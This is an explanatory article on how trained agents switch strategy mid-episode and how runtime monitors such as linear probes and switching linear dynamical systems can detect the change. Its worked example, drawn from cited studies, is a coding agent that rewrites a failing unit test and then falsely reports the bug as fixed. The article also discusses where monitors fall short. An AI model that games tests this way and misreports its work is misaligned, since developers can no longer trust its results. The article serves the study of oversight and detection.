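# Sudden strategy switches within an episode: how learned agents change mode and how monitors can detect it

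## Policies, episodes and the internal signals a monitor can read

A trained agent may pursue one strategy for part of a task and then change to another, sometimes within a few steps. An agent here is a program in which a learned model repeatedly chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and receives the result before choosing the next. The agent's *policy* is the learned rule that maps what it has seen so far to its next action. For a language model, an action can be as small as one *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. An *episode* is one complete run on a task, from first input to last action.

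A single policy can behave quite differently at different points in one episode. A *mode* is a way of acting that persists over several steps and shapes what the agent does next. A *switch* is a change of mode that is short compared with the time the agent spends in either mode, while *drift* is a slow change with no single point of change. Switches matter for safety because good behaviour early in an episode gives limited assurance about the rest of it. A *runtime monitor* scores an agent while it runs and can raise an alarm or hold an action. It has to detect the new strategy before the agent acts on it.

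### A coding agent that edits the test

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a function that fails a unit test, a short program that runs the function and compares the result with an expected value. The agent twice rewrites the function and runs the test, which fails both times. It then changes the expected value in the test file to whatever the function returns. When it runs the test again, the test passes, and the agent reports the bug as fixed.

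This is a case of *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists modifying or deleting tests among the known methods, and attributes the behaviour to training that rewards passing tests, which reinforces whatever makes them pass, whether a hack or a real repair. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests can verify that a patch passes, but not that the agent produced it by legitimate means.

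Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents take shortcuts to pass unit tests in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests to contradict the written specification and told the agents not to modify them, so any pass meant that an agent had taken a shortcut. On one set of tasks from real code repositories, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38% when agents could submit repeatedly and receive feedback on failed tests. This is consistent with agents taking shortcuts after they fail, but the increase is small, and a rate over whole episodes does not show the step at which an agent switched. Among the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, modifying the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating.

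Those figures describe 2025 models on tasks with no honest way to pass, and the behaviour is much less common in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then declared the tests converted. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of fourteen agent configurations never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done in any of their 12 runs. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered by Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

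The table puts invented token numbers on the episode.

| Event | Step | Token |
|---|---|---|
| The test fails for the first time | 3 | 1,400 |
| The test fails for the second time | 5 | 3,900 |
| Onset: the agent starts looking for a way to change the test | 6 | 4,000 |
| Commitment point | 6 | 4,060 |
| Alarm | 6 | 4,090 |
| Harmful action: the edit to the test file takes effect | 7 | 4,150 |

The *onset* is the first step or token at which the agent is in the new mode. The *commitment point* is the earliest point after which the action the model would choose no longer changes. For example, if an investigator resumed the model several times from token 4,030, some of the continuations might still go back to the function, but from token 4,060 onwards they would all edit the test. Neither event appears in the agent's log, so the investigator has to infer both.

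*Detection delay* is the number of tokens or steps between onset and alarm, here 90 tokens. *Lead time* is the number between the alarm and the action to be prevented, here 60 tokens. The two add up to the distance from onset to action, here 150 tokens, so each extra token of evidence a monitor waits for reduces lead time by one token. A monitor that needed 200 tokens after onset for a reliable alarm would raise it 50 tokens after the edit.

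### Hidden states and attention weights

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the computation. The network turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at each position:

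h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure.

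The vector at a given layer and token is called a *hidden state*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, so its hidden states contain roughly 100,000 numbers per token. They are interesting for monitoring because the model computes them before it produces the next token. The monitor in that study takes its input from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

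An *attention weight* is the share that one earlier token receives when the transformer computes its next hidden state. For the current position, the model computes a raw score for each position it can draw on, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that sum to one. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the coding episode, an investigator might measure how much weight goes to the developer's instruction and how much to the latest failure message. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own weights, so the investigator has to select heads or average over them.

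### Training and applying a linear probe

Nobody can read a strategy off 3,584 numbers by eye. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to do it. The linear version multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds the products together, and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if the hidden state is (2, −1), the weights are (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 0.82.

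To train such a probe for the coding agent, a researcher would collect hidden states from many episodes and label each state 1 if the agent had already turned to the test and 0 if it had not. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probe assigns less probability to the correct label, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Training the probe does not change the language model. Applying the probe takes one multiplication per entry of the hidden state, which is little enough computation to run at every token.

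The data need more care than the formula. Hidden states from one chain of reasoning are very similar, so a probe trained on some of them will score misleadingly well on the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by dividing the questions into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) applies the same principle to agents by keeping all runs of a task on the same side of the split. Its probes use the hidden state of the last token after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10 to predict whether the run will fail, and it compares them with a baseline given only the length of the run so far. The coding example needs such a comparison because the transcript is already long and contains two failure messages when the agent edits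 the test. A probe could score well by detecting those two failures without detecting anything about strategy. The training data should therefore include episodes in which the test failed twice and the agent kept repairing the function.

Even a well-trained probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden state. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use that information, and that the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property of interest. This is less of a problem for an alarm than for an explanation, because an alarm only needs to be accurate. But a probe that relies on a correlated feature will fail when that feature disappears. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and triage, but reject them as a basis for judging whether a model is safe.

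### Recall, false-alarm rate and AUC

Suppose a probe scores nine episodes. The agent switched to targeting the test in four of them, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. It did not switch in the other five, which score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A monitor that raises an alarm above 0.5 catches three of the four bad episodes, a *recall* of 75%, and flags one of the five good ones, a *false-alarm rate* of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but cuts recall to 50%.

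*AUC* (also AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the probe without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The episodes at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five good ones, the episode at 0.6 scores above four, and the one at 0.3 scores above three, so the AUC is 17/20 = 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

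Accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, only 17% of the hidden states from one model belonged to the positive class, so a probe that always predicted "negative" would have been right 83% of the time, with an AUC of 0.5. But a high AUC does not show whether a particular threshold would give a tolerable number of alarms over a long episode.

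### What a monitor may read

Actions are the easiest material to obtain, since the software around the model already has to execute them, but they are ambiguous. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests, so an alarm on every such edit would be useless. The study used a narrower screen for three signs: assertion lines (which state the expected result) removed from an existing test, markers that skip a test, and cases where the agent's version passed while the original tests failed. This screen still found 101 removed assertion lines, but neither of the other two signs. Sequences of actions carry more information than single ones. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, includes "repeated failed runs followed by a sudden minimal special-case edit" among its signs of test gaming, but only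 as supporting evidence.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, sometimes frankly. Zhang found agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. A second language model can read this reasoning. Zhong and colleagues tested language-model monitors that caught 86–89% of cheating attempts on short programming problems, but only 42–65% on more complex repository tasks. Written reasoning may also omit or misrepresent what the model will do.

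Monitors can avoid that problem by reading hidden states. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) uses probes that follow these states token by token through the prompt and the reasoning to forecast the final output, regardless of what is written in the reasoning. The monitor's operator must run the model or hold a copy of its weights, which rules out most outside users of a commercial model. Attention weights require the same access, and their meaning is less certain. Barez and colleagues note that they correlate only weakly with causal importance, so a token that receives a large share of attention may have had little influence on the action.

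### Change during training and change within an episode

Research on neural networks also describes sudden switches during training, which are different because training changes the network's weights, the numbers that define its policy. In the coding episode, the weights are the same at the first repair attempt and at the edit to the test. The policy responds differently only because the text has grown and now contains two failure messages.

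Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, give a clear example of a switch during training. They trained 99 very small networks to make a two-way choice from two inputs, motion and colour. At first only motion predicted the right answer, and on many trials the motion signal was weak. Later, with no announcement, colour began to predict the answer too. Each network computed

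choice = sign(g₁·w₁·motion + g₂·w₂·colour + noise)

where every input has a weight w and a gate g. After each trial, gradient descent adjusted both, with some random noise in the adjustments and a penalty that pushed the gates, but not the weights, towards zero. In 46 of the 99 networks accuracy then rose suddenly, on average 175 trials after colour became useful. "Sudden" had a definite meaning: the rise had to be steeper than in any of 99 control networks for which colour never became useful. Among networks with an additional hidden layer, 18.2% showed the same pattern.

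The switch is sudden, although nothing in the learning rule is, because the gate and weight are multiplied, so the larger one is, the faster the other grows. The colour gate opens only if the product of colour input, colour weight and current error exceeds the penalty, which was 0.07. The networks that later switched had an average colour weight of 1.2 when colour became useful. With an input of 0.22 and an error of 0.5, that gives 0.13, enough to open the gate. The other networks averaged 0.4, which gives 0.04, and their gates tended to stay shut. Löwe and colleagues call the larger weights "silent knowledge" because noise had built them up earlier, while the closed gate kept them from affecting any choice. When they gave a new set of networks the weights typical of the switching group, the proportion that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. No networks switched without noise in the updates.

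Each trial in the experiment was a complete episode of a single step, so the policy changed from one episode to the next. No comparable gate opens while a coding agent with fixed weights works on a bug, so the experiment is not evidence that a hidden build-up precedes the agent's visible switch. Finding out whether the agent's hidden states foreshadow a switch requires measurements within episodes. Training does affect the monitor in another way, because a probe fitted to one checkpoint, a saved version of a model partway through training, degrades when researchers apply it to another, according to Barez and colleagues. A developer who retrains the agent therefore has to test the probe again and probably refit it.

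## What counts as a mode, and how modes are found in hidden states

Measuring a switch within an episode requires a rule for deciding which mode the agent is in at each step. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a mode inside a language model, and the same conditions work for agents in general. As in the earlier definition, a mode must persist and must govern what comes next. Governing means that the same agent with the same input would tend to act differently in another mode. A mode must also be identifiable from data, such as hidden states or a log of actions.

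In a transformer, the text so far already fixes the probability of every possible next token, so a mode "governs" behaviour only as a summary of the part of the history that still affects what the agent does. For example, two episodes can end in the same failure message, but because of what happened earlier, the agent may go on repairing the function in one and turn to the test in the other.

### Three hard cases

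Suppose an agent runs a formatting tool whenever it sees a style error and otherwise carries on with its work. Its behaviour changes abruptly when an error appears and changes back when the error is gone, but the agent has not changed mode. It follows one fixed rule throughout, so knowing its earlier behaviour doesn't help predict its next action if the current input is known. An investigator can check this by presenting the same input after different histories and seeing whether the agent responds the same way. But a new input can start a mode if the agent keeps behaving in the new way after the input returns to normal.

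An agent changes mode when it moves between the stages of a plan. It may spend ten steps reading code, ten editing it and five running tests. These stages meet the definition of a mode because each lasts for a while and affects the next action. After the same error message, for example, the agent might open another file in the reading stage but change a line in the editing stage. An agent that does exactly what its developer wants may therefore switch several times per episode. An alarm on every switch would be useless, so the monitor has to identify which mode the agent has entered.

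The coding agent that edits the test is the least clear case of the three. In the invented episode, the behaviour lasts for 150 tokens but only two steps up to the edit, so whether it persists depends on whether persistence is measured in tokens or steps. The edit could also be an isolated action. An investigator could check by letting the agent continue and giving it another failing test. If the agent immediately edits the expected value, where earlier it would have tried to repair the function, the change governs later behaviour and counts as a mode, but not if the agent returns to repairing functions.

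A mode also differs from the state of the task because it describes the agent, as in "the agent is targeting the test" rather than "the test has failed twice." Investigators can easily assume that a network tracks either one when it does not. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, studied this problem using tasks whose true state is known at every step. In the simplest task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chooses about half the symbols, chance supplies the rest, and the agent earns a reward only if the final count is even. Allchin tested 103 new tasks of a type in which no symbol merges two states into one. In 86 of them, a probe could not adequately recover the task's state from the trained agent, although the same type of network can represent it. Most of these agents also earned little, but a few earned a high reward without encoding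 the state. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a network contains the variable an investigator expects, and the same caution applies to modes.

### Modes that designers build in

The identification problem disappears when a designer writes the modes into the agent. *When Should Agents Explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) does this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent must divide its time between exploiting, which means taking the action it currently rates best, and exploring, which means trying random actions or seeking out unfamiliar situations. The common method at the time was to take a random action with a small probability at every step, so exploration rarely lasted longer than one step and was hardly a mode. Pîslar and colleagues instead let the agent explore for an uninterrupted period, such as 10 or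 100 steps, and then return to exploiting within the same episode.

They compared two ways of starting an exploration period. A blind trigger ignores the agent's situation: it may be a counter, or a fixed probability such as 0.01 per step. An informed trigger uses a signal that the agent computes as it goes. Theirs compares the reward that the agent expected k steps ago with what has happened since:

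D = | V(s at t−k) − (discounted rewards received since) − γᵏ·V(s at t) |

Here V(s) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from situation s, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent expected 10 points, has since collected 2, and now expects 3 more. Ignoring the discount, D = 10 − 2 − 3 = 5. A large D suggests the agent has not learned this part of the game well. The agent starts exploring when D exceeds a threshold, which adjusts to keep the average switching rate near a chosen target.

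Across seven Atari games, with three training runs each, agents that switched modes within episodes scored better than agents that chose a mode at every step or once per episode. In one comparison, agents explored 10% of the time with either a blind or an informed trigger. The blind trigger spaced the exploration evenly, while the informed trigger concentrated it in some stretches and led to better learning.

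Kim, Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *An Autonomous Non-monolithic Agent with Multi-mode Exploration based on Options Framework*, also removed the threshold. In their agent, a learned top-level policy chooses among two exploration modes and one exploitation mode. Training therefore determines when the agent switches, but the designers still supply the list of modes.

In all these agents, the current mode is a variable in the program, and a monitor could read it. With the informed trigger, a series of disappointing results can start a switch, which resembles the coding agent's two failed repairs. But no programmer gave the coding agent a variable for "repairing the function" or "targeting the test". If it has such modes, training produced them, and an investigator has to look for them in its activations.

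### Modes that only learning produced

Activations can easily suggest modes, as an early study shows. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained a small network to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and keep it there. They recorded a whole layer's activity at each of 1,000 time steps and plotted each recording as a point in two dimensions using UMAP, which tries to keep similar vectors close together. The points followed one path while the agent swung the pole up and jumped to another when the agent began to stabilise it. While the agent balanced the pole, the points alternated between two paths, one for each direction of the cart. When they disabled parts of the network and the agent failed, its activity left these paths.

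Separate clusters and sudden jumps in activations fit the idea of modes but are not enough to establish one. The network here has no memory, so the same input always produces the same activity, whatever came before. By the test with different histories, the agent is following one fixed rule, and the jumps reflect changes in the position and movement of the pole and cart. Meyes and colleagues also caution that they studied only one type of agent on three tasks.

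Networks that take in the whole history provide better evidence. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a transformer to predict the next move of agents that visit coloured locations in a grid in a set order. The training data contained the agents' observations and moves but not their goals. A linear probe could still recover the location an agent was heading for, and its confidence increased as the agent moved. The network had learned to represent a subgoal that lasts for many steps, although it was trained to predict only the next move.

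To test whether this representation controls behaviour, the researchers replaced each hidden state h at a middle layer with h + U·h, using a different matrix U for each subgoal. Applying one matrix made the model head for the corresponding location. Applying several in the right order made it complete longer sequences, in orders it had not seen in training, with a high success rate. The intervention worked best near the middle of the network, whereas the probe could decode the subgoal from the middle layers through to the last. A layer where a monitor can detect a mode may therefore be a poor place to change it.

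Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a second network to produce the matrices without subgoal labels. It has a switching unit that either keeps the current matrix or replaces it. The network learned to keep each matrix for a variable length of time, and these periods corresponded to subgoals. However, the tasks were built from subgoals, so they had a clear structure to find, which ordinary text may not have.

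### The switching linear dynamical system

For language models, investigators usually fit a statistical model that assumes a small number of modes and estimates them from hidden states. The standard choice is the *switching linear dynamical system*. It starts from one hidden state per sentence, compressed from thousands of numbers to a shorter vector z. Each sentence t also has an unobserved mode s, numbered from 1 to K. Two equations describe how they develop:

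P(sₜ = j, given sₜ₋₁ = i) = Tᵢⱼ

zₜ = A·zₜ₋₁ + b + noise, with a separate A, b and noise level for each mode

The transition matrix T contains the probability of moving from any mode to any other, and its diagonal contains the probability of staying in each mode. If an agent stays in a mode with probability 0.95 per sentence, the mode lasts 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 sentences on average. Each mode has its own matrix A and vector b, which form a linear rule for how the hidden state moves from one sentence to the next.

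In an invented example, an investigator infers the coding agent's mode from a single number, z. In repair mode, the expected next z is 0.8 times the current z. In test-editing mode, it is 1 more than that. Both modes add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. At each step, the agent stays in repair mode with probability 0.95 and in test-editing mode with probability 0.90. Currently, z is 1 and the probability that the agent is in test-editing mode is 0.05.

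1. Before the next sentence arrives, the transition matrix raises this to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 9.25%.
2. The sentence gives z = 1.6. Repair mode predicted 0.8 and test-editing mode 1.8, so the result is 3.3 times as likely under test-editing mode, and its probability rises to 25%.
3. The following sentence gives z = 2.2, against predictions of 1.28 and 2.28. The probability rises to 66%.

These steps are the forward pass. A backward pass then runs from the end of the trace to the beginning and revises each estimate using the later sentences. In the example, it raises the probability for the first of the two new sentences from 25% to 58%, because the second makes it more plausible that the switch had already happened. The two passes together are called the *forward-backward algorithm*, and the revised estimates are the smoothed ones.

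The investigator initially knows neither the modes nor the rules, so a procedure called expectation-maximisation estimates each in turn. It starts with a guess at the rules and uses the forward-backward algorithm to compute the probability of each mode at each sentence. It then refits each mode's rule by regression, weighting each sentence by the probability of that mode. It also re-estimates T from the expected number of transitions, then repeats the cycle. Harrasse and colleagues run 50 rounds. To choose K, investigators compare fits using a criterion that rewards accuracy and penalises each additional parameter.

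The number of modes, K, affects measured persistence. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a statistical model with too many modes can split a real mode into identical copies without fitting the data any worse. Moves between the copies then count as switches, so measured persistence falls even though the language model hasn't changed. Persistence figures are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same K.

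### Four modes in 40,000 sentence transitions

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, applied this method to eight language models answering questions in mathematics, common sense and other areas. They recorded the final-layer hidden state at the end of each sentence of written reasoning, which gave about 40,000 transitions between sentences. They reduced these vectors to the 40 directions with the most variation, which together account for about half of the total.

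A single linear rule predicted the next hidden state with an R² of 0.51, meaning that it accounted for 51% of the variation. Its errors fell into several clusters, which suggested that the rule was averaging over different kinds of movement. A model with four modes reached an R² of 0.68 on reasoning that was not used to fit it.

Some of that improvement may not come from the modes, because the two models also treat the vectors differently. A separate, fairer comparison changes one component at a time. In that comparison, the full model reaches 0.74 and the same model with one mode reaches 0.58, so using several modes is still clearly better.

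The evidence that these modes persist is weaker. The 40,000 transitions come from about 9,800 traces, or roughly four per trace, which leaves little room for a mode to last. The modes are also specific to a model, so a monitor based on them would have to be refitted for each one. A system fitted to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics problems reached an R² of 0.73 on that model and task and 0.65 on that model with a different task, but only 0.48 when Carson and Reisizadeh applied it to Mistral-7B on the original task.

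### Base models and reasoning models compared

Harrasse and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further in step-by-step reasoning, using four such pairs and four sets of mostly mathematical questions. One of their measures is persistence, the proportion of sentences that stay in the same mode as the sentence before. Another is the distance between the transition matrix and random switching. If there are four modes, and the model stays in its current one with probability 0.85 and is equally likely to switch to any of the other three, this distance is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. If every mode is equally likely to come next, the distance is 0.

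| Model pair | Persistence: base | Persistence: reasoning | Distance from random: base | Distance from random: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Only the distance from random switching rises clearly in all four pairs. This result needs a check because the measure depends on the number of modes. A 0.85 probability of staying in the same mode gives a distance of 0.35 with two modes and 0.65 with five, and the smaller Qwen reasoning models used about twice as many modes as their base versions. Harrasse and colleagues also fitted three of the pairs with exactly five modes for each model. In these fits, both persistence and distance from random switching were higher for the reasoning model in all 12 combinations of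 model and question set. The table's mixed results for persistence may therefore come partly from the unequal numbers of modes.

Reasoning models also solve more problems, which alone might explain the difference. To test this, the researchers kept only the school mathematics problems that both versions of a model had solved. On 1,116 such problems, the Qwen-14B base model stayed in a mode for an average of 2.9 sentences, compared with 8.7 for the reasoning model.

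The method itself could also create persistence where there is none, because the network that compresses the hidden states learns to place neighbouring sentences close together. When the researchers retrained the network on random pairs of sentences from the same trace, the difference between base and reasoning models remained in all 12 combinations.

They also showed that the modes depend on the order of the reasoning, by shuffling the sentences within each trace and fitting the system again. Shuffling didn't change the vectors, so any modes that were merely clusters of similar vectors would have survived. On school mathematics problems, the average stretch that the Qwen-14B reasoning model spent in one mode fell from 8.0 sentences to 3.0. The switching model's R² for predicting the next state was 0.06 higher than a single linear rule's in the original order, but 0.35 lower after shuffling.

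The gains in the original order are small, however, ranging from 0.035 to 0.116 on the two mathematics sets. Reasoning models may stay in their modes for longer, but knowing the mode improved predictions less for them than for base models in all six comparisons.

In the state-swap test, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted linear rules but randomly swapped which mode used which rule. Predictions became substantially worse for every model, and more so in later layers. This confirms that the rules differ and apply at particular times. They describe the test as a causal intervention, but it changes only the statistical model, not the language model.

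Another of their experiments does intervene on the language model. Every 20 tokens, they nudged the hidden state of a base model towards the movements typical of the reasoning version. With the nudges, the base model solved between 22% and 60% of the problems it had previously failed in all eight attempts, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight new attempts succeeded. The baseline is zero only because they chose problems the model had failed, so some of the gain could be luck in the new attempts. Fresh attempts without nudges, and others with random nudges of the same size, would show how much of the gain is due to the modes.

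### Stages of reasoning

To find out what the modes correspond to, Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence with a stage of reasoning, such as planning, calculating, checking or giving the final answer. In the Qwen-1.5B reasoning model, a single mode contained 78% of the sentences expressing uncertainty and 68% of those checking earlier work. Final answers also fell mostly into one mode, while planning was spread over several. Carson and Reisizadeh interpret their four modes similarly, as breaking down the problem, putting together an answer, exploring, and possibly getting stuck in a loop.

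Modes found from agents' actions also tend to be stages of a task. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) recorded the tool calls of eight coding agents as they tried to prove programs correct, and fitted a hidden Markov model to the calls. This model also has hidden modes and a transition matrix, but each mode has a set of probabilities for the next type of call instead of a linear rule. The five modes they found were phases of work, such as reading files or drafting a proof. Agents moved between these phases differently, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from reading to drafting in 97% of cases and GLM 5.3 in only 43%. The model distinguished only five types of call. Repairing a function and changing a test would both count as "write", so the model could not separate them however much data it had.

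Hidden states pose a similar problem, because the fitting procedure is better at finding common modes. With vectors of 40 numbers, each additional mode needs 1,600 parameters for its matrix A, 40 for b and 820 for noise. If 200 of 40,000 sentences concerned editing a test, they would hardly be enough to estimate so many parameters, and the procedure would probably merge them into a larger mode, such as editing in general. Reducing the vectors to the directions with the most variation could remove the relevant information before the fitting starts. Finding no separate mode for reward hacking would therefore be weak evidence that a model has none.

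There is also little direct evidence about agents. Harrasse and colleagues say they do not extend their claims to tool use, long-term planning or agents, so it is still unknown whether a coding agent's hidden states have the same structure.

### Labelling a mode as misaligned

A fitted system's modes are only numbered, so identifying harmful ones requires separate evidence, such as outcomes. Harrasse and colleagues estimated whether the time a model spends in each mode is associated with correct or incorrect answers. Their method, PrefixGuard, uses these estimates to abandon reasoning that is likely to fail. It generates four partial responses, each up to a quarter of the token budget, and scores them partly by how much time they spend in modes associated with incorrect answers. It continues the best one, generates some new attempts and selects a final answer.

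PrefixGuard beat self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points. The comparison used only difficult problems, between 18 and 50 per combination, and the largest gain, 12.5 points, came from a set of 21. The score also includes other factors, such as how typical the transitions are, so the contribution of the modes alone is unclear. Still, the result suggests that the first quarter of a response contains some information about whether the final answer will be wrong, though a model can reach a wrong answer while working honestly.

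Carson and Reisizadeh come closer to the safety question, with a case study in which they call one mode "misaligned". They had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT reason about topics such as vaccination for about 50 sentences, and in some traces they inserted misleading prompts at chosen points. After each sentence they asked the model whether a related false claim was true, and computed a belief score from its probabilities for the two answers:

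belief = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

The scores tended either to stay near 0 or to rise sharply towards 1. Carson and Reisizadeh therefore fitted three modes: a factual one with scores below 0.2, a transitional one, and a "misaligned" one with scores above 0.8. The system predicted whether a model would end up accepting the false claim with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma. Its advantage over simpler methods is uncertain, because they report the simpler methods' accuracy as 52–68% in one place and 62–78% in another.

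The belief score supplies the separate evidence that a label needs, since it comes from the model's answers to a direct question. The new belief also tended to last, so it is more than a momentary reaction to changed input. But the label means only that the model accepts a false claim, which doesn't establish whether it is pursuing a harmful strategy. The investigators also caused the change, at points they had chosen. The coding agent turns to the test without being prompted to, and no obvious question, asked after each sentence, would reveal its strategy as directly. The case study shows that a switching system can follow a change that investigators already know how to measure, but not that the method can discover an unsafe mode by itself.

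### Smoothing needs the whole trace

Most of these results come from analyzing reasoning that was already complete. The forward-backward algorithm estimates the mode at each sentence using the whole trace, including later sentences, and the second network of Kobayashi and colleagues also had access to the whole sequence during training. A monitor running alongside an agent can use only what has happened so far. In the worked example, the smoothed probability that the agent had already switched at the first new sentence was 58%, but a live monitor at that point would have had only the forward pass's estimate of 25%. Measuring accuracy with smoothed modes therefore overestimates how well a live monitor would do.

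Harrasse and colleagues ran into this problem when they nudged a model while it was writing. Since they could not smooth, they assigned each hidden state to the mode with the nearest average vector. This is quick, but it ignores the earlier sentences and the transition matrix, so one unusual sentence can change the assigned mode. The forward pass alone would use the earlier sentences and the matrix, and it needs no future sentences. Both methods produce a sequence of numbered modes, so every change looks like a jump, even if the hidden state moved gradually.

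## Sudden switch or gradual drift

Whether a change counts as sudden depends on the time scale and on what the investigator measures. The coding agent is repairing the function at step 5 and targeting the test at step 6, so the change looks sudden at the scale of steps. But 60 tokens separate the onset from the commitment point, and the probability that the agent will edit the test might climb steadily over those tokens.

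A change is a switch when it is short relative to the modes on either side. In the example, a 60-token transition follows 4,000 tokens in the old mode, a ratio of 1.5%. If the modes on either side lasted only 100 tokens each, the ratio would be 60%, and "drift" would be the better word.

Whether a switch looks sudden also depends on what is measured. A log of actions always shows a jump, because the agent either edits the test file or doesn't. But the probability of the edit can take any value between 0 and 1, and an investigator can estimate it by resuming the model many times from the same token. Anyone who calls a switch sudden should therefore specify both the quantity and the time scale, as in "the probability of editing the test rose from 10% to 90% within 60 tokens".

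### Threshold crossings and state jumps

Two processes can make behaviour change suddenly. In a *threshold crossing*, some internal quantity changes smoothly, and behaviour changes when it passes a certain value. For example, each failed repair might move the coding agent slightly closer to targeting the test, with no visible effect until it switches. In a *state jump*, the internal state itself changes abruptly, with few or no intermediate values. For example, the model might produce an unlikely token that begins a sentence about the expected value, and the rest of the plan follows from that sentence.

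A monitor can warn of a switch in advance only if the switch occurs when a rising quantity crosses a threshold. If the monitor can measure that quantity, it can estimate how far the quantity is from the threshold and when it will cross. No such quantity rises before a state jump, so the monitor can detect the new mode only once it has begun.

In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) describe a state jump mathematically. One of their examples comes from a demonstration in which Anthropic's model Claude stopped coding and started looking up pictures of Yellowstone. They treat the model's possible outputs as a mixture of two modes, coding and browsing. Up to a certain token, the text has the same probability distribution in both modes, but within the next k tokens the two distributions become almost completely different. Li and colleagues call such a stretch a critical window.

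Under these assumptions, no monitor can predict which runs will switch, because any text the model produces before the window is equally likely in either mode. The model computes its hidden states from that text, so they add no information about the mode. A detector applied before the window would therefore have an AUC of 0.5.

Real models may not meet these assumptions exactly. Suppose two failure messages raise the chance of a switch at the next step from 0.1% to 3%. If the hidden state reflects this, a monitor could report that the risk is 30 times higher, but 97 of every 100 such alarms would be followed by a step without a switch.

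Another example from Li and colleagues shows that there is no sharp line between a sudden switch and gradual drift. It models solving a mathematics problem as a series of steps towards or away from the solution. In a strong problem-solving mode, each step goes forward with probability 0.5 + Δ, and in a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The critical window then lasts on the order of 1/Δ² steps, however long the response is. Ignoring constants, that is 16 steps for Δ = 0.25 and 400 for Δ = 0.05. When two modes differ only slightly at each step, their difference takes many steps to show and looks like drift.

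Researchers who study climate and ecosystems classify sudden changes by cause. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes three causes: slowly changing conditions remove a system's stable state (a bifurcation), random noise pushes the system out of that state, or conditions change too fast for the system to follow. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) adds a fourth, a single large shock.

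The best-known warning sign, slower recovery from small disturbances, applies only to bifurcations. If disturbances shrink at a rate |λ| per step, recovery takes about 1/|λ| steps. As a bifurcation approaches, |λ| falls, and a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 lengthens recovery from 2 steps to 10. Disturbances then accumulate, which usually raises the variance of the measurements and the correlation between successive ones. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes stress that the other three causes produce no such slowing, and that stronger noise alone can raise the variance.

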